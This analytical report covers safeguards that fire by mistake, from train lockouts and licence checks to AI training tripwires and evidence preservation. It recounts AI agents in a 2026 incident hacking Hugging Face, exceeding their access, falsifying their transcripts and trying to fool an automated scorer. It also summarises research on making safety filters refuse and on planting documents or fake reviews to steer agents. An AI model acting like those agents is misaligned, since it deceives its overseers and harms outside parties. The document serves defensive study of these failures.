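Newag denies installing anything to make its trains fail or to keep rivals from servicing them. Its white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish railways safe?", 2025) blames SPS for taking on the work without a licence for the control software. It says that unauthorised interference can cause many kinds of anomalies and that any train with altered controls should stay out of service until a licensed company has checked it. The paper also argues that Newag had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns hurt the reputation it relies on to sell new trains.

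Newag could have had a financial motive even if the work made up a small share of its revenue. The company's own chronology lists it among the losing bidders for the overhaul, and it later charged for getting the trains running.

The technical evidence also counts against Newag's denial. Poland's national computer emergency team considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. A director of another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that his company had 23 types of vehicle and had seen this behaviour only in these trains. Newag at first suggested that the hackers might have added the code themselves, but later said in its lawsuit that they had installed no modified software. Woźniak also points to a copyright warning on the drivers' displays, which seems to have appeared when a train moved despite having stood still for more than 21 days. The lock used the same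 number of days, even though separate computers run the displays and the controls. None of this proves who wrote the code or who ordered it, and Newag says its source code contains no such function.

Newag sued SPS and the Dragon Sector researchers for almost 6 million zloty (about €1.4 million). The trial opened in Warsaw on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to exclude the public. Newag accuses them of infringing copyright by copying the software and decompiling it, which means translating it back into a form people can read. The EU's highest court has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a function that keeps it from working properly. Newag argues that changing a stored setting is not a repair, so the decompiling was unnecessary. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need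 to understand the engine.

Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim seeking an apology and compensation for the trains' downtime, and that Poland's antitrust authority and prosecutors had taken up the matter. Newag says the antitrust authority had declined to open a case in 2022, treating it as a private dispute about access to software.

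### Who gets hit, and how long it takes to notice

Any false trigger affects someone who has done nothing wrong, but licence checks are unusual in how easily their intended targets can escape them. A pirated copy of Windows with the check removed never contacts the server, so a fault like the one in 2007 can't affect it. The counterfeiters of FTDI's chips kept their money. In both cases, the harm fell on customers who had left the safeguard in place or had never heard of it.

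A central server's error can affect thousands of people at once, as Microsoft's did, but simultaneous failures are hard to miss. Microsoft knew within hours because people all over the world were complaining about the same thing. The problem with FTDI's driver was noticed after a few weeks. The Polish trains failed a few at a time, at a workshop new to that model, so the obvious explanation was that the workshop was incompetent. Its customer believed this and fined the workshop. About 20 months passed between the first requests for help and the public reports.

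This suggests that owners of AI hardware should be able to share reports of lockouts. A small company whose chips lock without explanation may suspect its own technicians, as the developer in Germany suspected a son. If the company could see that ten others had the same problem that week, it would check the licence server first.

Makers don't always soften their safeguards after a scandal. Microsoft moved from disabling Vista to warning its users, FTDI stopped altering chips, and Apple restored the phones that Error 53 had disabled. All three sold to a large public that could complain loudly, and Microsoft also controlled the channel that delivered FTDI's driver. Newag, which had only a handful of railway companies as customers for these trains, went to court. Logisticon ended its shutdown after three days under pressure from one very large customer. In Virginia, legislators rather than vendors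 introduced the waiting period.

### Whether strict checks reduce copying

Companies defend strict checks by arguing that copying deprives them of income they need to develop new products. This argument has some merit. A penalty that people notice can also change behaviour further back in the supply chain. A manufacturer that fears its products will stop working after sale has a strong reason to make sure its chips are genuine. It may never hear about a warning message that only the final user sees.

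FTDI's experience is only weak evidence about whether disabling counterfeits drives them out of the market. Hackaday reported that fakes and clones were still extremely common in the supply chain in 2016, so the 2014 episode had not eliminated them. But the driver that disabled them had been in wide circulation for only a few weeks, which is hardly enough time for manufacturers to change suppliers. A driver that kept disabling counterfeits for years might have done more.

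A company gains from blocking a copy only if the person locked out then buys the product. Some do, but others find a way around the lock, switch to a free alternative or do without, so the number of blocked copies doesn't measure the gain either. To measure it, the company would have to compare sales with and without the strict check while other things stayed the same, for instance by introducing the check in some countries before others.

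Even when a lock increases sales, its benefit is only what it adds beyond a milder check. Suppose a company has a million paying customers, and 200,000 other people use unlicensed copies of its $100 program. If 4% of the copiers would buy the program after a warning and 5% after a lock, the warning would bring in $800,000 and the lock $1 million, so locking adds only $200,000. If each false lock costs an honest customer $50 in lost time, false locks on 4,000 customers, or 0.4% of those who paid, cancel out that gain.

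The company may see it differently, because it doesn't bear most of that cost. If a false lock costs the company only $5 in support calls, locking is profitable until 4% of its customers are locked out by mistake. Between 0.4% and 4%, the company profits from a lock that does more harm than good overall. Damages like those in Virginia's law narrow that range by shifting some of the customers' losses to the company.

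Locks on AI chips have a different purpose from software copy protection, and in one respect it is easier to achieve. A regulator succeeds by stopping a smuggler from using stolen chips, even if the smuggler never buys a licence. However, smugglers have at least as much reason as software pirates to find a way around the lock.

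## Work and evidence lost when a safeguard fires

When a false trigger halts an AI model's training, the owner loses the work done since the last saved copy. If the safeguard also erases the saved copies, the owner loses the whole run, along with most of the evidence that could show whether the trigger was false.

### Work lost since the last checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run from which the run can restart. According to *MoFa* (2025), it contains the model's weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the seeds of the random-number generators. After a stop, training resumes from the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done since it was saved.

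After each stop, a training run has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more frequently reduces the repeated work but takes time away from training. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that the checkpoints of large language models are too big to write within one training step, and that the storage network is often slower than the network used for training.

The Young-Daly formula gives the best compromise. Let δ be the time it takes to save, M the average time between stops and τ the time between checkpoints. Saving uses up a share δ/τ of the run. A stop loses half an interval on average, which costs a further share τ/(2M). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, at

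τ = √(2δM)

If saving takes one minute and the run stops every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. A false stop then loses about 10 minutes of work, plus the time to restart.

Suppose the restart takes another 10 minutes. On 16,384 chips, the number Meta used to train Llama 3, one false stop would waste about 5,500 chip-hours, or $11,000 if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A safeguard that can wait a minute for the run to save its progress would avoid most of the repeated work.

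The investigation can easily cost more than the lost work. Keeping all the chips idle for three hours would cost about $98,000. The paused run's state is in storage, so the owner could use the chips for another job in the meantime. However, the new job would overwrite the chips' memory, which an investigator might want to see.

Erasing the checkpoints is far more expensive. Meta's published figures for Llama 3 cover 54 days of training, or about 21 million chip-hours, worth $42 million at the same price. That is almost 4,000 times the cost of the false stop. An erasure at a random moment would destroy half of that work on average, but one on the last day would destroy nearly all of it. The company also could not recover the 54 days.

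### Ordinary faults that look like danger

Large training runs often stop even when no safeguard intervenes. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Of those interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and hardware failures caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Automatic recovery still kept the run training productively more than 90% of the time.

More recent runs have similar problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which is about nine a day if each server holds eight chips.

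| Training run | Chips | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 3 days |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3 hours |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours |
| Meta at larger scale | About 100,000 | 18 minutes |

At the largest scale, recovery could take 10 of those 18 minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised that share to 80% by restarting only the group of chips with the fault while the others kept running.

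A tripwire has to ignore nearly all of these interruptions. Suppose it mistakes 1% of them for sabotage, with each error independent of the others. In a run like Llama 3's, it would fire falsely about four times. If it only paused the run, the company would lose a few hours. If it erased the checkpoints, the run would have a 1.5% chance of surviving all 419 interruptions. To raise that chance to 95%, the tripwire could mistake no more than about one interruption in 8,000 for sabotage. A 54-day run on 100,000 chips would have about 4,300 interruptions, and the limit would be one in 84,000.

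A crash with a clear error code is easy to recognise as a fault, but sometimes training gets worse without any error message. ByteRobust, a system for keeping large training jobs running, detected 5,948 of these implicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips, or about 65 a day, along with 38,236 explicit ones.

Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, may be the hardest fault to recognise. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In the Meta job on 32,000 chips, such corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines in investigations that took from several hours to several days.

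In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. This could easily have set off a tripwire designed to detect tampering with the weights. The engineers traced the jump to a faulty machine by working out which machine had held those parameters and testing it. If a safeguard had erased the model, they would have had no damaged parameters to trace.

Many faults also leave no broken hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of a 256-chip system, restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures. An investigator who finds every chip working therefore can't conclude that someone interfered.

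### What an investigator needs

The most useful evidence about an AI agent is often its log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" to mean any record generated when the system is used, including the model's instructions, written reasoning and tool use, the results it received, and the time of each event. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) considers the reasoning especially important because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them.

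A log records what a model did once, but an investigator may want to know whether the model would do it again. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, says investigators need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data.

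Running the model requires its weights. A replacement trained in the normal way would differ slightly and might not misbehave in the same situations. To get identical results from repeated training on one machine, Salpekar and colleagues had to fix the order of the data and turn off several features that speed up the calculations.

A running machine's memory can hold evidence of which programs were active and what they were connected to, but Infosec Institute's *Security+: Basic forensic procedures* notes that the contents of memory and processor caches disappear as soon as the power goes off.

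For this reason, Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, tell system administrators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Their order for a typical computer is:

1. the processor's registers and cache
2. memory, running processes and network tables
3. temporary files
4. disks
5. logs and monitoring data on other machines
6. the physical configuration and layout of the network
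7. archives

Guidelines for collecting digital evidence advise against shutting a machine down before collection is complete. They also advise collecting evidence before analysing it, keeping signed and dated notes, and recording everyone who handles the evidence, so that a court can trust it later.

Waiting to collect evidence is risky if an AI agent is still attacking something. Brezinski and Killalea recommend cutting off outside access before collecting, which would also contain most agents. But they warn that disconnecting a machine can trigger a dead-man switch that wipes the evidence. They had in mind traps left by intruders, but a chip designed to erase its secrets when it loses contact with its authoriser would also wipe evidence if an investigator unplugged the network cable.

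### What each response leaves behind

| Evidence | Machine frozen and disconnected | Machine shut down | Storage erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Logs on the machine | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Memory and running processes | Kept | Lost | Usually lost |
| Logs already sent elsewhere | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A pause belongs in the first column only if the machine stays powered and its memory stays untouched. Saving a checkpoint and giving the chips to another job preserves no more evidence than a shutdown. If the suspicion concerns only one eight-chip server, holding it for a week would cost about $2,700 at $2 per chip-hour, and the run could continue with a spare in its place.

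Zeroization belongs in the last column even though it leaves the disks intact, because nobody can read the logs without the keys.

OpenAI used several of these measures in response to its agents' misconduct in July 2026. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the company took the service offline but preserved its storage, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, so the two companies might have been investigating the same incident. If a safeguard had wiped the account first, responders would have lost this evidence of a connection.

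OpenAI also wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised and installed a clean system on each, a process called reimaging. Reimaging removes any programs an intruder has hidden, but it also destroys any evidence that hasn't been copied. The company kept the weights of the research model that had driven the attack. It moved them to restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

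### A safeguard that hides its own mistakes

Suppose a safeguard erases 1,000 of a company's AI runs in a year. If 10 of those runs were dangerous, 99% of the erasures were mistakes. If 900 were dangerous, 10% were mistakes. The company can't tell which happened if the only evidence was in the erased runs.

If dangerous runs are rare, the company can infer from the count that the safeguard wrongly erases at most about 1% of harmless runs, because false erasures can't outnumber all erasures. But the company still doesn't know p, the chance that an alarm is true, which it needs to decide whether erasing is better than pausing.

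It also can't learn from individual mistakes, as nuclear operators did from their reactor trips, because an eraser leaves nothing to study.

Tests before deployment only partly solve this. A company can count the monitor's false alarms on known harmless cases, but Gao found that the rate can be much higher on other cases, so the company needs evidence from real use to measure the rate there.

Losing evidence is less serious when other evidence survives. A drilled hole shows that someone attacked a security module, even after the keys are gone, and a missing server shows that someone took it. The loss is greatest when a monitor triggers the safeguard because of a model's reasoning or behaviour, since the erased system may hold the only record of them.

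If a safeguard erases the evidence of why it fired, people are likely to believe what suits them. Its designer can say each erasure prevented a disaster, while the owner of the lost run can call it a malfunction. When Newag and the independent workshop blamed each other for the trains that wouldn't start, researchers could examine the software because the lock had left it intact.

Surviving records can also correct an early explanation of a real danger. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack described agents trying to steal the answers to a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on the agents' transcripts, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a general way to fool the scorer. This finding points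 to different repairs, such as removing the impossible tasks rather than only hiding the answers more carefully.

After a safeguard fires, its owner needs to know whether the danger was real, because other machines might be running copies of the same model. This applies even to a device that will fire only once, where it is most plausible that learning hardly matters as long as the device prevents a catastrophe.

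### Keeping the records elsewhere

A company could avoid much of this loss by continuously sending its logs to a system that the safeguard can't erase. An AI agent's logs could include the instructions, reasoning and actions that led to the alarm. That record would be enough to recognise many false triggers, such as those caused by an authorised security test or a badly worded task.

Even if a company kept backups, the contents of memory just before an erasure would usually be lost, because the company could hardly copy them every few minutes. One copy of the memory of the 16,384 chips used to train Llama 3, at 80 gigabytes per chip, would fill about 1.3 petabytes.

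Even text logs can be too long for people to read. In the Hugging Face case, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The three investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Their data omitted a small part of the activity.

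Secrecy is a harder problem for backups, especially backups of model weights. If an eraser is meant to keep a model away from thieves, a backup gives them a second copy to steal. The company could encrypt the backup and keep the key somewhere else, but whoever held the key could then restore the model, so the safeguard would lock the model away instead of destroying it. That may well be the better design, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted the model permanently destroyed.

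An intruder can also falsify the records before they leave the machine. In July, some agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. A separate log server would have stored the false entries. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators not to trust the programs on a compromised system. For an AI agent, this suggests recording network traffic and commands from outside the environment it can control, and comparing those records with its transcript.

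### Legal duties to preserve evidence

Erasing a system can also destroy evidence that a court or regulator wants. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states asked OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack. The request covered material about earlier incidents, staff warnings and any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve this material could lead to spoliation sanctions, penalties for losing or destroying evidence. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* calls such a notice the standard first step before litigation.

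The request also covered "all materials relating in any way to" the unreleased model, which presumably includes its weights. If an automatic safeguard had erased them after the letter arrived, OpenAI might have faced sanctions even if the trigger was a mistake. If the safeguard had fired in July, the weights would already have been gone when the letter arrived. By locking the weights away, OpenAI stopped people from using the model but kept it available as evidence, though it then had to guard the weights.

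Legal interest in the records soon grew. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A public-interest law group later sued OpenAI in a California state court, arguing that the company had known its agents were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The federal AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to preserve weights and telemetry, so they could not safely rely on an eraser that destroyed both.

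### The log that members of Congress requested

Even when a log is preserved, who may read it can remain unsettled. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI in July to release the agents' traces. On 10 August, Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members asked OpenAI to publish the incident logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August.

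OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood released their 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI replied to the lawmakers on 31 August by referring them to these and other public accounts, but did not release the logs. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient, writing on 2 September: "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release".

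The outside investigation had significant limits. OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' first message board in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published analysis, and allowed only 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says it took no payment, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. It also credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and inviting the investigators back twice to fill gaps. But it acknowledges considering how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outsiders.

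Publishing the raw logs would also be risky, because they contain working attack methods and other organisations' credentials. OpenAI could remove the credentials, but the attack methods appear throughout much of the record. Letting investigators whom OpenAI had not chosen read the full logs in confidence would meet Casar's strongest objections without making the attack methods public.

Several of the questions Casar listed as unanswered concern how often OpenAI's safeguards fail. He asked how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access during training or testing, and how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its permitted limits. Outsiders would need these counts to estimate how often the models behave dangerously and what share of that behaviour OpenAI's monitors miss. He also asked about reports that monitoring had been disconnected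 during earlier tests.

Pressure on OpenAI continued through the autumn. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent the company 16 questions of his own and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its model pause in place until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

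## Setting off a safeguard on purpose

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops thieves from guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock its owner out by typing wrong passwords on purpose. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees with predictable usernames, and each lockout wastes half an hour of work worth $30. Someone who spent $100 to lock every account would do $300,000 of damage.

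A lock that expires after 15 minutes keeps most of the protection. At five guesses per lock, a thief gets 480 guesses a day and would need more than 5,000 years to try a billion passwords. But a saboteur can renew the lock every 15 minutes. Some services therefore check where the attempts come from, and still allow logins from a laptop the owner has used before.

### Damage per dollar

To someone who wants to cause harm, a safeguard is worth setting off if it does a lot of damage for the money. Let T be the cost of an attempt, q the chance that it works, N the number of systems that one trigger stops and D the damage to each. The expected damage per dollar is

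ratio = qND / T

Suppose a competitor can fake signs of a break-in for $10,000, and the fake signs trigger a company's safeguard half the time. The company has 100,000 AI chips that each rent for $2 an hour and cost $30,000 to replace.

| What one trigger does | Damage if it works | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses one eight-chip server for a day | $384 | 0.02 |
| Pauses all 100,000 chips for a day | $4.8 million | 240 |
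| Destroys all 100,000 chips | $3 billion | 150,000 |

The ratio has to be compared with what the attacker could achieve without the safeguard. If cutting the data centre's power for a day cost $1 million, that attack would have a ratio of 4.8. The fleet-wide pause gives the competitor a ratio 50 times better, while the single-server pause is of no use to it. A false trigger may also look like an accident, which lowers the attacker's risk of getting caught.

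A low false-alarm rate in ordinary use does not prevent someone from setting off a safeguard on purpose. Someone who knows what triggers a monitor may be able to make it misfire almost every time, even if it misfires only once in a million ordinary runs.

The attacker may also want to get the safeguard removed. The company in the earlier example would remove its eraser after five false erasures, so an attacker could provoke five and then act without the risk of erasure.

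### Making safety filters refuse

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to make language models' safety filters reject harmless requests. Many programs insert a user's request into a saved template before sending it to a model. The researchers assumed that an attacker could alter this template, for instance through a software flaw. They used an automated search to find short pieces of text that did not look obviously dangerous but made a filter reject as many harmless requests as possible.

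Adding about 30 characters of text made Llama Guard 3, a filter whose internal workings are public, block more than 97% of requests. When the search for that text could use only the filter's answers, the filter blocked between 51% and 87%, depending on where the text was placed. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, rejected less than 16%. Newer filters were not necessarily harder to trigger. With the text in a random position, Llama Guard 3 rejected 84% of requests and the original Llama Guard rejected 54%.

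Zhang and colleagues tested two defences that other researchers had developed against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to each request, and the other adds protective text. Both made refusals harder to provoke, but with either defence in place, the filters caught fewer than 30% of the harmful requests and wrongly rejected more than 10% of ordinary ones.

An attacker who can edit someone's templates could also just break the program. The main advantage of provoking refusals is that the user may blame the AI company and never look for an intruder.

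Filters are sometimes easy to set off. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of similar requests without them.

### Planting a document

Other attacks don't require access to the user's computer. Many AI services search a collection of documents, such as web pages, and give the results to the model along with the user's question. An attacker can make the model refuse to answer by planting a document in the collection. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) found that models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable to this attack.

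In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted texts containing a command to answer a plainly dangerous question instead of the user's. With 785 of these texts among more than five million, GPT-3.5 refused 92% of 4,232 harmless questions, or about five for each planted text. Newer models mostly ignore such commands. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on GPT-5.2 and got at most 5.6% of questions blocked.

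Li and colleagues then developed a method that uses documents containing no commands. The documents make the subject of a harmless question seem dangerous or legally restricted, for example by describing an invented court order. When they planted one document per question, GPT-5.2 refused or failed to answer between 69% and 95% of the questions in three standard test sets.

They also tested six defences on GPT-5.2. Rewording the question cut the success rate from 69% to 44% on one test set but had almost no effect on the other two. A fake-news detector cut it from 76% to 54% on a different test set. A second check on each refusal changed the rate by less than three percentage points, because the planted document gave a plausible reason for refusing.

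Preparing each document took about 17,000 tokens, which would cost 17 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million. Suppose a refusal wastes $1 of a user's time and the attack works 76% of the time. The expected loss to users is then about 4 times the preparation cost if one person asks the question, and about 4,400 times if 1,000 people ask it. These figures leave out the cost of getting the document into the collection, which could be small for a public forum and very large for a hospital's private records.

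The same document can also work on models from different companies. Documents that Li and colleagues developed with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, blocked 83% of one set of questions on GPT-5.2. The researchers attribute this to developers training similar ideas of risk into their models. A company's backup model from a second developer may therefore refuse the same question as its main model.

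When a model refused in these tests, the user lost only an answer, which may be easy to find elsewhere. A refusal in the middle of an agent's work could do more harm, as could a rule that suspends an account after several flagged requests.

### False warnings that win customers

An attacker can also profit directly from a false alarm. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, studied AI agents that choose services such as taxis and tours by reading reviews. They planted reviews that accused the genuine providers of endangering customers and recommended an invented competitor, which the agents then chose 60.4% of the time. When the reviews accused the providers of unethical conduct instead, the agents chose the competitor 8.2% of the time, about as often as when the reviews simply praised it.

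Four fake reviews on a page of 120 worked almost as well as 32. In a test of commercial browser agents, Microsoft Edge's assistant chose the competitor in all 20 trials, and Perplexity's Comet chose it in 12. Software that screens for hidden commands helped little because the fake reviews contained no hidden commands. One detector let all of them through, and another let through 78%.

### Destroying the keys or blocking the licences

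Petrie considers two attacks on the systems that supply his chip lock with licences. The first is to destroy the keys that sign the licences. Every chip that relied on those keys would stop working permanently once its allowance ran out, because the matching public key is built into the circuit and the authoriser couldn't switch to a new one. If this happened to a million chips that cost $30,000 each, the loss would be $30 billion.

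He recommends encrypted backups in several places, strict control over who can enter them, and hardware security modules to hold the keys. An intruder who reached one of these modules could destroy its copy by setting off its tamper response, but the backups elsewhere would still be safe.

More backups make the keys harder to destroy but easier to steal. With five complete copies, a saboteur has to destroy all five, while a thief needs only one. Petrie suggests guarding against theft by requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys. If five parties each hold one part and any three can sign, a thief needs three parts and a saboteur has to destroy three. If k of n parts are enough to sign, the thief needs k parts and the saboteur has to destroy n − k + 1. Raising k therefore makes theft harder and sabotage easier, a trade-off that also applies to voting among industrial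 sensors.

His proposal to use different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage if someone steals or destroys a key. But he also wants several types of block on each chip, possibly with different kinds of cryptography. If each type had its own key, a thief would need every key to run a chip, while a saboteur could stop it by destroying any one.

The second attack is to cut the channel that carries the licences. Petrie's multi-day licences make this attack more expensive, because they leave time to restore contact through his fallback channels. Suppose it costs $20,000 a day to keep the authoriser offline. If the 100,000 chips had no allowance in reserve, stopping them for a day would cost the attacker $20,000, a ratio of 240. With weekly licences renewed halfway through, all the chips could keep working for at least three and a half days after the channel was cut, so a one-day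 stoppage would cost at least $90,000 and the ratio would be at most 53. If the same authoriser served ten such fleets, the ratio could be ten times higher.

That reserve does not help if the attacker can also cut the chips' power, because the chips restart with no allowance. An attacker can cause power and network failures at the same time, even if the two may rarely coincide by accident.

### Pressure on the authoriser

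None of these countermeasures helps if someone forces the authoriser to withhold licences, because no licences would arrive even with the keys safe and the channel open. Threatening an official could be enough. Petrie leaves who should authorise chips, and how they should decide, outside the scope of his paper.

A government that controlled the authoriser could also stop another country's chips during a trade dispute. This would be a false trigger, because the chips would not have been stolen or misused. Ansari warns that remote control over chips would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. He contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and can't shut them down remotely. Even without a lock in the hardware, a government can cut off foreign users quickly. The US order of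 June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours.

The threat alone might be enough to win concessions, much as Logisticon used its shutdown to demand payment from Revlon. But a government that used the lock this way would give every other country a reason to buy chips elsewhere or make its own. That risk should restrain the government in an ordinary trade dispute, though it might care much less about future sales during a war.

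Sharing control among several governments makes abuse harder, but if any three of five can approve a licence, three allies can still block it. Nobody has built such a system for AI training, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. His open questions include what happens when a government doesn't respond. An attacker who cuts a government's connection could help block a licence if silence counts as refusal, or stop that government from refusing if silence counts as approval.

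### The Triton shutdowns

In 2017, intruders caused false shutdowns at a Saudi petrochemical plant, probably by mistake. They had gained access to the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers, which shut it down when conditions become dangerous. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that their malware, Triton, could reprogram the controllers to let a dangerous condition continue. In the worst case, the plant could have released toxic hydrogen sulphide.

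The first shutdown came on a Saturday evening in June, when only a skeleton crew was on site (CyberScoop, 2019). Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives two conflicting accounts of what happened next. Julian Gutmanis, who helped to investigate the later attack, says that Schneider examined the system, blamed a mechanical fault and declared it fit for use. Schneider says that it was not on site, and that the plant removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. By its account, their memory had been cleared when they lost power, and the company found no fault and returned them. Either way, the plant restarted and the intruders kept their access for two more months.

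In August, six controllers shut down. The plant had left the system in "program" mode, which allows changes to its software, according to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery*. When the malware tried to change the software, an internal check failed and the controllers stopped the plant. The owner brought in security specialists only after these repeated failures, and they found the intruders. Gutmanis said the outages lasted at least a week in each affected part of the site. On 21 December, the Canadian government warned others about the malware in an alert that is now on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's website.

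For the people running the chemical process, these were false shutdowns, since no pressure or temperature had become dangerous. But the controllers had correctly detected a fault in their own software. Stopping a plant over an internal fault usually just means lost production, but here it exposed an attack that could have killed people.

The June shutdown could have exposed it too. Engineers who have seen many harmless trips expect the next one to be harmless, and they are usually right. Suppose an intruder causes one trip in 100, and engineers find a fault after 60% of the ordinary trips but after none of the intruder's. If they find no fault, the chance that an intruder caused the trip rises from 1% to about 2.5%. Suppose also that ordinary trips happen once in six and a half years, while an intruder who is still there has a 50% chance of causing another within two months. A second trip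 within those two months raises the chance of an intruder to about 33%.

"No fault found" is therefore a reason to keep looking, especially if the system trips again. At the Saudi plant, antivirus software had also flagged a hacking tool, and someone had connected remotely to the engineers' workstations from the office network. The engineers who studied the controllers may never have seen those warnings. OpenAI's staff also had a warning they could have acted on in June 2026, when they traced a security alert to AI agents under test but let the test continue.

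Investigating every unexplained trip would also be expensive, and a saboteur could exploit that by causing many trips. The plant could limit the cost by checking the network's records first and calling in specialists only if those checks or a second trip gave grounds for suspicion.

### Harder to provoke, slower to act

Zendel and colleagues defended agents against false safety warnings by telling them to treat a warning as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts behind it looked alike. An agent could mention such a warning but needed independent support before rejecting a provider because of it. In tests on three models, the attacker's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%.

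Under this rule, however, an agent also has to wait before acting on a true warning from a single source. Suppose a passenger reports on Monday that a taxi company's brakes are failing, and nobody else reports it until Friday. An agent that books 50 rides a day with the company would send it another 200 customers before then. The agents in the tests still mentioned the planted hazard in 98% of their answers, so a person reading them could decide to be careful, but a customer whose agent books the taxi without asking would not have that chance.

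Zendel and colleagues did not measure how the rule handles genuine hazards, or how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could write a few more reviews in different styles and from different accounts. The rule would then delay true warnings while making false ones only slightly harder to produce. It works better if it requires evidence that is easy for honest people to provide but hard to fake, such as an account with years of varied reviews. Review sites already analyse such histories, but a new customer with a true warning wouldn't have one.

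Chip safeguards involve the same choice. Longer licences, or a rule that two sensors must both detect tampering, make them harder to set off on purpose but slower to stop a thief. How long a safeguard can safely wait depends on how quickly the harm could happen. A few days may be acceptable for a complaint about a tour guide. If a monitor detects an AI model copying its own weights to an outside server, the copy could be complete within minutes, and there may be no second source to confirm the report.

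## Designing triggers whose mistakes can be undone

A safeguard can act quickly on weak evidence if its owner can reverse the action. Designers can also make false triggers rarer by adding steps before the action. Nearly all of these measures give a real danger some extra opportunity to cause harm, and how much depends on the design.

### Halting as little as possible

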